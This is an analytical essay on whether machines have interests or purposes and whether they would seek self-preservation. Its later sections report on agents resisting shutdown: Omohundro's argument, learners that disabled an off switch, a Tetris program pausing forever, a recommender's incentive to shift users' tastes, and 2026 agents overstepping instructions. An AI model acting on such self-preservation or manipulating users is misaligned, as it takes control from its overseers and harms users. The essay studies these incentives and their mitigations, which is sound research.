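Basl asks whether current machines are moral patients, meaning things whose welfare people must consider for those things' own sake. He takes a thing's welfare to consist of its interests and examines two kinds of interest a machine might have.

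Psychological interests depend on attitudes, such as liking or disliking something, and not on sensation alone. A being that could only see colours would be no worse off if it were left in darkness, and a being that felt the sensations we call pain but could not mind them would be no worse off for feeling them. Newborn babies may be able to do little more than feel pain and dislike it, but that is enough for their pain to matter. Basl sees no evidence that chess computers or missile guidance systems have attitudes, and he does not count a program's announcing its dislikes as evidence if someone programmed it to do so. He accepts that a sceptic might prefer to be agnostic, but the sceptic would then have to be agnostic about toasters and corkscrews too. Even if a chess computer did have attitudes, nobody could tell whether it enjoyed chess or hated it, and he thinks people are excused for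 ignoring interests they cannot discover.

What he calls teleo interests come from being organised towards an end, so a thing can have them without having a mind. He argues in six steps that machines may have them.

1. A thing can have a welfare without being conscious. He assumes this rather than defending it, to give machines the best possible case.
2. Natural selection gives the parts of plants ends. Maples have leaves because leaves helped their ancestors to survive, and a maple that can't grow them is defective.
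3. Whatever promotes a plant's ends is in its interest. This doesn't depend on what people want, or on an arbitrary decision about what to count as good for a plant.
4. Designers give machines and their parts ends too.
5. No difference between plants and machines explains why ends would give rise to interests in plants but not in machines.
6. So if plants have interests, machines also have them.

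The conclusion is conditional, so someone who thinks only conscious beings can be better or worse off can accept it and still deny that either the maple or the car has interests.

Some philosophers also deny that having ends implies having interests. They hold that calling water good for a maple means only that water helps the maple reach a certain end, which leaves open whether reaching that end makes the maple better off. This doubt is more pressing for machines. A landmine's end is to explode, so if whatever promotes a thing's ends is in its interest, the landmine has an interest in its own destruction. That sounds absurd, although a salmon that dies after spawning raises a milder version of the same problem for living things.

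### Whether a machine's function belongs to its users

Basl thinks the best objection is that a machine's ends belong to the people who make and use it. He separates two versions of this objection, one of which is that machines exist only because people have a use for them. But many crops also exist only for that reason, and a drought would still be bad for a field of corn after the farmer had abandoned it.

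The other version is that we can't explain a machine's ends without mentioning its designers' intentions. Basl compares this to a parent who influences a child's choice of career. We might have to mention the parent to explain why the child wants a promotion, but the promotion still benefits the child. Dogs also have interests, even though human intentions help explain why they are as they are.

These replies show that a thing's ends can come from outside it and still belong to it, but not that a machine keeps its ends when its users change their minds. Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) describes a vending machine built to accept American quarters. Suppose its owner ships it to Panama, where some coins have the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as a quarter. If the new owner chose the machine for its ability to detect those Panamanian coins, it now works correctly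 when it accepts one and makes a mistake when it accepts an American quarter. The reverse was true in the United States, yet nothing inside the machine has changed.

If a machine's interests follow from its function, the journey has also changed what is good for the vending machine. A maple's interests don't change when someone ties a washing line to it, because the tree still needs water and light. A chess engine is more like the maple in this respect than the vending machine is. Its search and scoring rule work together to find winning moves, and would still do so if the owner ran the program only to keep a room warm. Basl's reply is therefore more convincing for machines with a lot of internal organisation, even though that organisation came from designers or from training.

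Dennett used his example to attack the familiar view that a chess computer's goal of winning is artificial and derived from people, while human purposes are original. In his view, nobody's purposes are original in that sense. Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, repeats the suggestion that humans are survival machines for their genes, products of a design process that took no more account of our purposes than an engineer takes of a vending machine's. *The Biological plausibility of Dennett's Account* objects that this misunderstands how natural selection works. The two histories do differ, because a programmer intends a chess engine to win, whereas natural selection has no intentions. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that a goal is unreal just because an outside process produced it, since an outside process also produced human hunger.

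### Interests that would not matter much

Basl thinks that even if machines have teleo interests, people can ignore them in practice. Using a machine for its intended purpose normally serves its ends, provided the user also maintains it. When a machine's interests conflict with those of beings that have attitudes, the latter take priority. Similarly, a person who doesn't want children does nothing wrong by choosing to be sterilised, even though this frustrates the biological end of some organs. Basl also imagines biologists who grow a million trees and destroy them to learn how plant life began. He argues that this would be permissible if it had no other bad effects, so even a very large number of teleo interests can give way to human curiosity. He concludes, "You may recycle your computers with impunity." He admits that the thought experiment won't persuade anyone who already thinks a million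 trees matter more than satisfying that curiosity.

Others set the threshold lower. *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* treats having a good of one's own as enough for minimal moral status, below the level that sentience brings. This disagreement is about what people owe such a machine and doesn't affect how the machine will behave.

On Basl's account, if plants have interests, a chess engine has an interest in winning. He counts a chess engine playing against itself as a conflict of interests, though not one that anybody needs to settle. A robot vacuum would have an interest in clean floors and in whatever helps it clean them, such as a charged battery. Driving back to the charger would then be acting for its own good, which is self-interest in the strong sense.

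This would make the popular argument's first premise false, but it would hardly affect prediction. We work out what is good for the vacuum cleaner from what people designed it to do, so we learn nothing from its interests that we didn't already know from its function. A pocket calculator would have an interest in giving correct answers, even though it has no goal on any of the accounts considered earlier. The CoinRun agent, which people trained to collect a coin, would be acting against its own interest each time it ran past the coin to the end of the level, so an observer who relied on its interests would predict the wrong behaviour.

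Training may also create different ends from those natural selection creates. Natural selection favoured maples that survived long enough to reproduce, so survival is among a maple's ends. *The Resource Frame*, an essay about what AI does not inherit from evolution, points out that training adjusts parameters to reduce the loss on a task, and the system's own persistence isn't part of that objective. A system can still learn survival-oriented behaviour if the training data or the task contains it. *The Selfish Machine* supports the general point by describing evolution as more or less Darwinian. The more that intelligent designers direct selection, the less it resembles the kind that gave animals their drives. So even if a spam filter has ends in the way a maple does, its end is to sort mail correctly, and deleting the filter frustrates that end only because a deleted filter sorts nothing.

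### Purposes that people impose

In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, which introduces his *Mind & Language* paper on the subject, Shea (2026) grants that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes. But he argues that they currently act for purposes that come from outside them, whereas living agents have purposes of their own.

His earlier distinction between outcome-directedness and goal-directedness concerned what happens inside a system. Here he considers where the system's purposes come from. A hand-coded chess engine can have a goal in the demanding internal sense, even though people gave it the purpose of winning. The same applies to a vacuum cleaner that heads for its charger.

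Shea holds that purposes in nature arise in synergy with goal-directed behaviour, and that current AI systems lack this synergy even when they pursue goals that nobody intended. Failing to do what the designers wanted is not enough to give a system a purpose of its own. A badly made key that opens the neighbour's door doesn't do what the locksmith planned, but it has no purpose of its own either. The CoinRun agent does much more than a key, since it gets past monsters and pits, but its tendency to go right, even when that means running past the coin, still came from a training process that people set up.

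Shea argues that this view is not prejudiced in favour of biology, though it can look that way, because what gives a thing a purpose of its own is not specific to organic things. He thinks AI systems could develop towards having their own purposes, and he sees "tiny hints of that already". He regards this as a choice for people, who could instead develop AI into more powerful tools and leave living things as the only source of purposes.

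Shea's position is compatible with much of Basl's, because machines' interests, if they have any, could rest on purposes that people imposed. But if self-interest means acting for purposes of one's own, Shea's argument implies that narrow systems don't have it.

### Self-production as the source of goals

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, has a more specific account of what machines lack. Living things are autopoietic, meaning that they continually manufacture themselves. He describes this in terms of constraints, which limit what physical and chemical processes can do. A cell's membrane, for instance, limits what can enter the cell. In a living cell, the constraints produce one another:

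- Metabolism makes the cell's building materials, including proteins and the fats that go into membranes.
- These fold and assemble into working parts only because conditions inside the cell are right.
- The membrane and its transport proteins keep those conditions right by controlling what passes in and out, and they are themselves made of materials that metabolism produced.

If any part of this cycle fails for long, the rest fails too. Jaeger concludes that every organism has the basic goal of keeping itself going, that nobody had to give it this goal, and that its other goals serve this one. For example, when a bacterium swims towards nutrients, the food helps it rebuild the parts that allow it to swim. Setting goals in his sense requires no thought or intention, so even the simplest organism does it.

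An algorithm, by contrast, gets its objective, data and computing environment from people. Jaeger accepts that it can have purposes and some autonomy, but thinks it always acts on somebody's behalf. Putting it in a robot doesn't change this, because someone else still has to provide the sensors and motors. A vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger looks rather like the bacterium, but the electricity only powers its motor and brushes, which people have to make and repair. *A Matter of Time (2026)* similarly says that present machines depend mostly on people for both their repair and their goals. It warns that calling every stable system an agent would hide the difference between norms that a system's own organisation generates and goals that an observer or designer assigns to it.

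The contrast is even sharper for a chess engine. Jaeger notes that people can store an algorithm, erase it and load it again without affecting its performance, while an organism must keep working to stay alive. A more convincing difference than storage is that organisms make their own parts. Laboratories can freeze bacteria and revive them years later, but the revived bacteria go back to making their own parts, which a reloaded engine doesn't do.

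This supplies the difference between plants and machines that Basl says is missing, one that might explain why only plants have interests. A maple makes its own leaves and repairs its own bark, so there is a reason to say that water is good for the tree itself and not just for a purpose someone gave it. One can dispute whether self-production is what makes things good or bad for a system, but this view avoids the trouble with the vending machine, because a new owner can't change what a maple needs to keep making itself.

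On this account, a bacterium "sets its own goals" in the sense that its goal arises from its own organisation, unlike a chess engine's. But the bacterium did not choose to pursue survival and can't decide to stop, any more than a chess engine can give up on checkmate. The origin of the goal also implies nothing about how freely or flexibly the bacterium can pursue it.

*A Tale of Two Animats (2017)* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It examines animats, simple artificial creatures whose behaviour looks intentional to observers. The paper attributes this appearance to the observers, and argues that a system has intrinsic goals only if it has the right kind of internal causal structure. Some of the animats don't even meet the conditions for being causally separate from their environment. The paper still accepts that describing the animats as having goals is useful, because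 behaviour that looks directed must have some cause worth looking for.

### Basic agency

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also start from a bacterium, which keeps adjusting its behaviour to survive. They call this basic agency and use three criteria for it: interactivity (perceiving and responding to surroundings), autonomy (acting without constant direction) and adaptability (changing behaviour through experience). They argue that current AI systems fall short of basic agency because these systems optimise outcomes that someone specified in advance.

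But a pricing algorithm that keeps learning from its customers seems to meet all three criteria. It responds to demand, sets prices without asking anyone and changes its policy when sales fall. Formosa and colleagues exclude it because people chose profit as its objective, which amounts to a fourth criterion about where goals come from. The chess engine fails this criterion too, even if it taught itself to play. The vacuum cleaner also fails it, and is less adaptable because it adjusts to furniture but not much else.

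The three criteria come from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, observes that their version doesn't mention goals. She thinks an account of artificial agency must include goals and identify the people who set them. Her example is an algorithm that monitors a user's mental health. It might learn by itself to recognise a warning sign and plan to suggest a helpline, but that plan is a sub-goal of the designers' goal of improving the user's wellbeing. She extends this even to artificial life forms that could reproduce. Their offspring would exist because scientists had found reproduction a cheaper way to get the next generation.

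Popa is mainly concerned with responsibility, and the origin of a goal matters for that. If the algorithm overestimates the risk of self-harm because its designers chose to err on the side of caution, we need to know that to judge who is responsible for the result. Her reasoning is less convincing as an account of whose goals they are, because sheepdogs have goals of their own even though their breeders also had a use in mind for them.

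### What would have to change

None of these accounts rules out an artificial system with its own purposes. Formosa and colleagues allow that future artificial systems could have basic agency without consciousness. Jaeger is much more doubtful. He thinks an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals, using materials far more flexible than today's, and he expects any such system to come from a biology laboratory.

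*How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized (2015)* describes what an artificial version might involve. The ultimate goal of the agents in its theory would be to reproduce fast, and they would estimate how well they were doing at it. Any other goal, such as moving quickly, would be a sub-goal that they could drop as soon as something else helped them reproduce faster. The paper also gives a strong reason not to build them, which is that their ultimate goal would have nothing to do with what people want.

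More computing power would help a chess engine find better moves, but it would not bring the engine any closer to having interests or purposes of its own, because the engine would still have no way to replace its goal.

### Where a goal comes from and what it does

A functionalist can accept that people impose all of a chess engine's purposes and still deny that this affects whether the engine is an agent. *Agency as a functional kind* (Davoody Beni, 2026) defines an agent by its ability to model the outcomes of its possible actions. The definition applies to natural and artificial agents, however they acquired that ability. A chess engine that searches through possible continuations clearly meets it. A robot vacuum meets it when comparing routes on its map, but not when a fixed rule sends it to the charger.

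*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) argues that AI systems have no goals of their own. It draws on Aristotle's contrast between natural things, such as an oak, whose ends come from within, and artefacts, such as a bed, whose ends come from their makers and users, and it classes AI systems as artefacts. Nothing in the nature of wood makes it suitable for sleeping on, but once a carpenter decides to make a bed, it has to be stable and roughly level. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity, meaning that if something is to reach a certain end, certain other things must be in place.

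A system needs the means to reach its end, regardless of who set that end. A chess engine that aims at checkmate has to keep enough pieces to force it, because a king and a single knight can't, and so does a human player who loves the game. A pricing algorithm rewarded for a whole season's profit may have to hold back stock for the busiest weeks, although nobody told it to. Fourie argues that systems with imposed ends can therefore develop regular patterns of behaviour that their designers did not foresee. He adds that other surprises come from accidents, such as when a user's unusual request interacts with a feature that nobody had tested with it. Neither kind of surprise requires the system to have a purpose of its own.

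Some defenders of the strict view connect self-made goals with unpredictability. Jaeger holds that organisms build their own constraints and so can behave in ways that nobody could foresee even in principle. An algorithm may surprise people, but only because they can't follow every step of its calculation. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models (2024)* similarly defines agents as systems that can develop new goals while pursuing their original ones. For example, a hungry capuchin monkey learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and then has a new goal that an observer could not have fully predicted from its hunger.

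These arguments support part of the popular argument's third premise, because if a system can acquire new goals, an observer can be wrong about those too. They give much less support to the argument's conclusion. If an algorithm can be predicted only by carrying out every step of its calculation, anyone without the time or the computer to do that can't predict it in practice. And something with a purpose of its own doesn't always behave in very varied ways. The maple has the strongest claim to such a purpose of anything compared here, yet a gardener can predict that its branches will grow towards the light and when its leaves will fall.

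In the strong sense, the first premise is true of all six test cases if having interests requires attitudes or self-production, since nothing known about these devices suggests that they have either. If functions are enough, the premise is false, but the devices' interests are then just the functions that people already knew about. Knowing where a goal came from can still help an observer guess what it is, because a vacuum cleaner from a factory probably cleans floors. But the guess can be wrong, as it was with the CoinRun agent, and an opponent who already knows that a chess engine is playing for checkmate learns nothing about its next move from being told that the goal came from someone else.

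## Self-preservation as a means to a task

A machine without interests or purposes of its own might still have self-interest in the weak sense, because it can't finish its task while it is switched off.

The best-known argument that almost any goal leads to self-preservation comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives the example of a program that aims to play good chess. The program can't play while it is off, so it should try to stop people turning it off. Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot sent to fetch coffee. If the robot works out that it can't bring the coffee once someone switches it off, it has a reason to prevent that, even if it doesn't value its own existence. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the general claim that systems with very different final goals would adopt the same instrumental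 goals, such as staying on, keeping their present goals and acquiring resources.

Omohundro went further in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He predicted that a chess robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources unless people designed it very carefully. He was talking about systems powerful enough to model how their actions would affect the world, so today's chess engines aren't really counterexamples, even though they beat every human player and do none of these things.

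### What the argument requires of a system

For the argument to apply to a particular system, three things have to be true of it.

1. Its outputs can affect whether it keeps running.
2. Its objective or training signal comes out worse if it stops.
3. Something links the two. This could be a model that predicts which actions lead to a shutdown and what the shutdown would cost, or training in which some actions led to shutdowns and lost reward.

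An ordinary chess engine meets none of these conditions. Its moves change only the position on the board. Its training signal, if it has one, comes from positions and finished games, and developers don't normally count a power cut as a loss. Nothing in its rules or its training games represents the computer it runs on. It will play a checkmate even if the program closes as soon as the game is over.

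*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project, makes a similar case against Omohundro. Designers define a chess program's goal relative to a search space, the set of positions that legal moves can reach, and the goal has no meaning outside it. More computing power lets the program search that space better but does not let it consider unplugged cables or stolen hardware. The post concedes that a wider search space would change this. Its example is a military drone that can identify and kill people. If someone taught the drone chess, it would not be surprising for it to kill its opponent.

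The reply works for chess engines because the rules of chess are tightly defined. Designers of other systems may include more in the search space than they realise. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) mentions a program that learned to avoid losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. Pausing was one of the actions available to it, so it could do this without leaving its narrow task.

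A robot vacuum cleaner meets some of the conditions for this kind of self-preservation by design. Its movements determine whether the battery runs flat, a flat battery leaves the floor dirty, and its map shows where the charger is. But its designers made the connection between charging and cleaning when they wrote the rule that sends it back to the charger. The machine doesn't work out that it needs power to clean, so its self-preservation extends only as far as that rule, and it does nothing to stop its owner from switching it off.

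A spam filter could in principle keep itself running by junking the e-mail that orders its replacement. However, its training scored only whether each label was right, and no example connected a label with the filter's removal. If it did junk that e-mail, it would be because the e-mail looked like spam.

### Tracing paths from a decision to a reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise test for the first two conditions. It uses a causal diagram like the one for the mouse and its cheese, with points for the system's decision and its utility. The system can have an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable *X* only if a path of arrows runs from the decision to *X* and on to the utility.

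To define the incentive itself, they ask whether it would make a difference if the system could choose its effect on *X* separately from its other effects. Let *X*(*d*) be the value that *X* would have taken if the decision had been *d*. There is an incentive if, under every optimal policy and for some *d*,

E[*U* with *X* set to *X*(*d*)] ≠ E[*U*]

where *U* is the utility and E stands for the average, given what the system observes before deciding.

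Their main example of such an incentive is a recommender, a system that chooses posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so a path runs from the decision through the opinions to the reward. Suppose a calm post has a 0.5 chance of a click today and leaves the user's tastes alone, so tomorrow's post also has a 0.5 chance. An inflammatory post has only a 0.4 chance today, but it gives the user a taste for such posts and raises tomorrow's chance to 0.8. Over the two days, the calm post yields 1.0 clicks on average and the inflammatory one 1.2, so the best policy is to show the inflammatory one. Without the change in tastes, the inflammatory post would yield only 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 clicks, so the recommender has an incentive to control the user's tastes.

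The user's initial opinions also affect clicks, and a recommender would get more clicks if it could choose them. But the causal diagram has no arrow from the recommender's decision to those opinions, because the user already held them when the decision was made. The recommender therefore has no instrumental control incentive over them.

Everitt and colleagues suggest changing the recommender's reward to the number of clicks that a separately trained model predicts the original user would make. In the example, the calm post then earns 1.0 and the inflammatory one 0.9, so the recommender picks the calm post. The reward no longer depends on the user's changed tastes, although the posts may still change those tastes as a side effect. The new reward works as intended only if the model predicts the original user's behaviour. If its training data came from people whose tastes had already shifted,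 the prediction would include the effect the designers wanted to remove. To avoid this, the designers could train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were the only one on offer.

The same test works for a system's own operation. A chess engine can't finish its game if the computer is turned off, but its moves don't affect the power supply. A robot vacuum cleaner's movements do affect its battery charge, and so how much floor it cleans. They can also affect whether it is switched off, since a machine that drove under the sofa whenever its owner approached would be harder to switch off and might clean more floor. A vacuum cleaner that learned its whole policy from a reward for cleaning could therefore have an incentive to hide, but an ordinary one with a fixed charging rule does not.

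The test is much more useful for ruling incentives out than for predicting behaviour. Everitt and colleagues prove that without a path, no choice of numbers can create an incentive. If there is a path, some choice of numbers creates one, but the diagram doesn't show whether those are the real numbers or how strong the incentive is. The test also requires enough knowledge of the causes and effects to draw the arrows. Finally, the definition concerns optimal policies, and a trained system may not have learned one.

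### Incentives that training can hide

A recommender that counts only today's click would choose the calm post, which has a 0.5 chance of a click against the other post's 0.4, even though shifting the user's tastes would bring more clicks in the long run. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call such an incentive hidden, because changing the user would improve the system's performance but the way it is trained keeps it from learning to do so. They asked whether changing the training method could reveal the incentive without changing the reward.

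In one of their tests, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's current reward by 0.5 points and raises its next reward by 1 point. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 points a round and one that always defects gets −0.5, so cooperating is better over time. But the researchers set the discount factor to zero, which makes the learner count only the current reward and should lead it to defect. Ordinary learners almost always defected.

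The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies of a system learn side by side. At regular intervals, the method replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as how fast they learn. Large populations trained this way often learned to cooperate, although each learner's reward and discount factor had not changed. Selection between learners favored behavior with long-term benefits that their individual learning did not take into account.

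Even without selection, the incentive did not always stay hidden. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. The learner usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw the reward for cooperating after it had already cooperated, which made cooperation look better than it was. But the researchers had given the learner one artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting and started the game as if it had just cooperated. Without a start like this, it always learned to defect.

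They also built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top of the page always made a user more interested in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. The recommender was a small neural network trained by supervised learning to predict clicks. In each of 20 trials, the researchers trained 20 recommenders with population-based training and 20 without it. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, and also made the mix of users and their interests change faster. Compared with equally accurate recommenders trained without it, those trained with it changed their users more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

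The simulation doesn't measure how much real recommenders change people, because the researchers programmed those changes into the simulated site. It does show that the training signal alone doesn't determine which incentives a system will follow. Krueger and colleagues trained every recommender on the right answers, one click at a time. That kind of training doesn't make a system sensitive to later effects, but selecting among the recommenders did. A company that tried several recommenders and kept the one with the most clicks after a month would be selecting in much the same way.

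The researchers proposed moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from whatever it sets up. In the prisoner's dilemma, this brought cooperation down to nearly normal levels, though small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. On the news site, moving the learners did not reduce the changes in users.

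### Learners that ignore interruptions

Whether a learning system comes to resist its off switch also depends on how it learns. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it back in before it gets any reward. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, the average reward for working outside is 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its designers wanted it to fetch the boxes, but their interventions have in effect changed its task.

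Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as if no one will ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as temporarily overriding the learner's choice of action, rather than as an event in its surroundings. They compare Q-learning, which updates its estimates using the value of the best action in the next situation, with Sarsa, a similar method that uses the value of the action actually taken next.

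In one of their proofs, an agent can repeat an action that gives a reward of 0.9 per step, or get 1 per step by going through a place where a person sometimes forces it to take an action that gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.5. Without interruptions, the higher-reward route is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and the other is worth 1.8. If the person interrupts at least half the time, the higher-reward route is worth less than 1.75.

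Sarsa learns these lower values because its update uses the next action taken, which is often the forced one, and so it avoids the place where interruptions happen. Q-learning also learns that the forced action brought no reward, but this lowers only its estimate for that action. Its estimate for the best action there doesn't change, so it still takes the route with more reward. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa also becomes safely interruptible if its update uses the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

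These results concern what the methods learn in the long run, and they require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. People therefore can't interrupt it every time from the start, but they can interrupt it more and more reliably as it learns. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any environment with computable, deterministic rules, so even a highly capable agent won't necessarily resist interruption. They leave open whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible.

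*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested four training methods in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first went to a button that disabled its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the route gave a small reward but made many of the agent's later moves random. One of the methods, evolution strategies, tries variations of a whole policy and favours those with the highest total reward.

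| Learning method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Corrected Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

All four methods had the same reward within each world, but only two learned to protect themselves. Someone who knew only the goal could not have predicted which two. The methods that left the off switch alone also did not avoid damaging themselves, because they did not account for anything that changed their actions, whether a supervisor or a drink.

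Corrected Sarsa is just as indifferent as Q-learning, even though it learns about its own current policy. This counts against a previously common explanation, that Q-learning is indifferent because it can learn about one policy while following another. Langlois and Everitt conclude that indifference depends on the exact objective a method satisfies in the long run, and in particular on whether that objective takes changed actions into account.

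A Q-learning system learns to avoid shutdown, as it would any other loss, if losing power or being removed is an event in its environment. Suppose a pricing algorithm can earn 100 a day indefinitely at a low price, or 120 a day at a high price that brings a 20% chance each day of its owner removing it for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, the low price is worth 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000, and the high price is worth 120 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 429. If its training includes such removals, the algorithm will learn to charge the low price. This is self-preservation in the weak sense, but the algorithm can only set prices, so its only way of staying in use is to set prices that its owner accepts.

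### From useful to likely

We can't predict that a system will try to stay on just because it would benefit from doing so. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) separates two claims that people often confuse: that things like survival and resources would be valuable for an agent to have, and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow reach his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible likewise has no reason to stop and gather resources on the way. Only the second claim lets us predict behaviour, and whether it holds depends on what the agent would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives.

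To test that claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and asks whether it is more likely to choose some of its options than others. For any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He does find that the agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its current desires and choosing options that allow more choices later. In some decisions, these biases may also favour survival.

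One reply is that nobody gives a useful machine random goals. Some random desires would be best satisfied if the machine were switched off, but hardly anyone would build a machine for a task like that. Gallow grants that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task, but sets the point aside. It matters a great deal for narrow systems, because we usually know the task and can ask how much an interruption would disrupt it. Fourie limits his argument about necessary means to goals that a system pursues over a long period in a particular environment. An interruption would disrupt the work of a translation program that finishes with each sentence much less than that of a machine that has to keep a warehouse stocked all year.

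Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), finds a different kind of vagueness. The argument assumes that survival "promotes" most goals, but it needs an account of what promoting a goal means. If anything that makes success slightly more likely counts, then a vacuum cleaner promotes clean floors by staying on for one more second, but knowing this gives us very little help in predicting what it will do. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the related point that an agent might want power without wanting it enough to do great harm, as a state can seek power without destroying its neighbours.

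Defenders sometimes reply that convergence doesn't depend on the details of any particular AI system. *Instrumental convergence*, an online article, compares inferring convergence to finding a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. Even without knowing what the machine was for, we could infer that technologically advanced aliens had built it, because builders with many different purposes would use such cables. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* quotes Zack M. Davis's version of this reply, that convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans, and answers that predicting what an AI system will do still requires a view about how it selects plans.

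The off-switch experiment supports that answer. All four learners could disable the switch, but only two learned to do so. In 2026 some general-purpose agents overstepped their instructions, but they could run code, use other software and draw on a vast amount of human writing, so their behaviour is weak evidence about a narrow system that can do none of this.

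## What knowing a system's goal lets one predict

Knowing a system's goal helps predict some aspects of its behaviour more than others. Knowing that a chess engine plays to win helps a great deal in predicting the result of a game, somewhat in predicting the engine's next move, and hardly at all in predicting the positions in which it will make a serious mistake.

### Predicting the result without the moves

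Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which rise when a player does better than expected and fall when a player does worse. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 400 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1 / (1 + 0.01), or 0.99. A club player facing an engine rated 1,200 points higher can expect about one point in a thousand games.

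The same player has very little chance of naming the engine's moves. Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen moves are worth considering in a typical position. If the player guesses among six plausible moves each time, the chance of getting 40 in a row right is about 1 in 10³¹. Some moves, such as recapturing a queen, are easier to predict, but nobody could hope to write down the whole game in advance.

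Elo ratings are calculated from past results, without reference to goals, but a rating is a good guide to the next game only if the player is still trying to win. Suppose an engine's owner secretly reverses its scoring rule, so that it looks for the worst move. Anyone relying on its rating will confidently predict the wrong result, and knowing about the change would correct the prediction. An observer also has to know how good the system is at pursuing its goal, since beginners play to win too.

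### Why Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves

The people who build a strong chess engine are in much the same position as its opponents. Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain why in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

A toaster's designers can imagine someone putting bread in and work out what the heating element will do to it. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designers' minds, so if someone puts a cloth in the toaster, it will heat that too and may set it on fire. For Deep Blue to work like this, its programmers would have had to store a move for every position it might face, and there are far too many positions for that. Even if they had managed it, the machine would have played no better than they did, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov.

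To build a machine that played chess better than they did, Deep Blue's programmers had to give up predicting its move in a particular position, such as how it would answer an attack on its king. They could still be confident that its moves would tend to steer the game towards a win. Deep Blue was strong because it could work out where a move would lead more accurately than they could, and its moves surprised them for the same reason.

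This argument is convincing about people working unaided, but a weak player with a copy of the machine could often have found its next move by running it. IBM also published Deep Blue's logs in 2000, so anyone can now look up which moves it considered and how it rated them. Its programmers could be confident only about a tendency, since Kasparov had won the first match 4–2 in 1996 and won the first game of the 1997 match. Forecasts about later engines are much safer. The chess writer Albert Silver wrote in *Komodo 8* (2014) that an engine running on a smartphone would by then have beaten Deep Blue easily.

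Yudkowsky compares predicting an outcome from a system's goal to being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict the driver's turns but expects to arrive at the airport, and would expect the same if the journey had started from a different house. The passenger expects this because they believe the driver wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the city.

A reader quoted in *Seq rerun belief in intelligence*, an online discussion of the example, objects that coin tosses are also unpredictable individually but predictable in total. In 1,000 tosses, heads will come up between 469 and 531 times about 95% of the time, yet a coin has no goal. This shows that a predictable result doesn't prove that something was aiming at it. But we need the probability of heads on each toss to predict the coin's total. If someone bends the coin so that it lands heads 60% of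 the time, the total rises to about 600 and nothing brings it back. A driver who finds a road closed takes another and still reaches the airport, and we can predict this without knowing the probability of any particular turn.

### Reading too much into a single move

Not everything a skilled system does serves its goal. Kasparov reportedly made the mistake of assuming it did when he played Deep Blue in 1997. Near the end of the first game, Deep Blue was losing and made a rook move that ended its resistance at once. *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014) gives the statistician Nate Silver's summary of the move, which was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good". In Silver's account, as retold by Boyd of the University of Houston, Kasparov decided that such a strange move must be a sign of superior intelligence.

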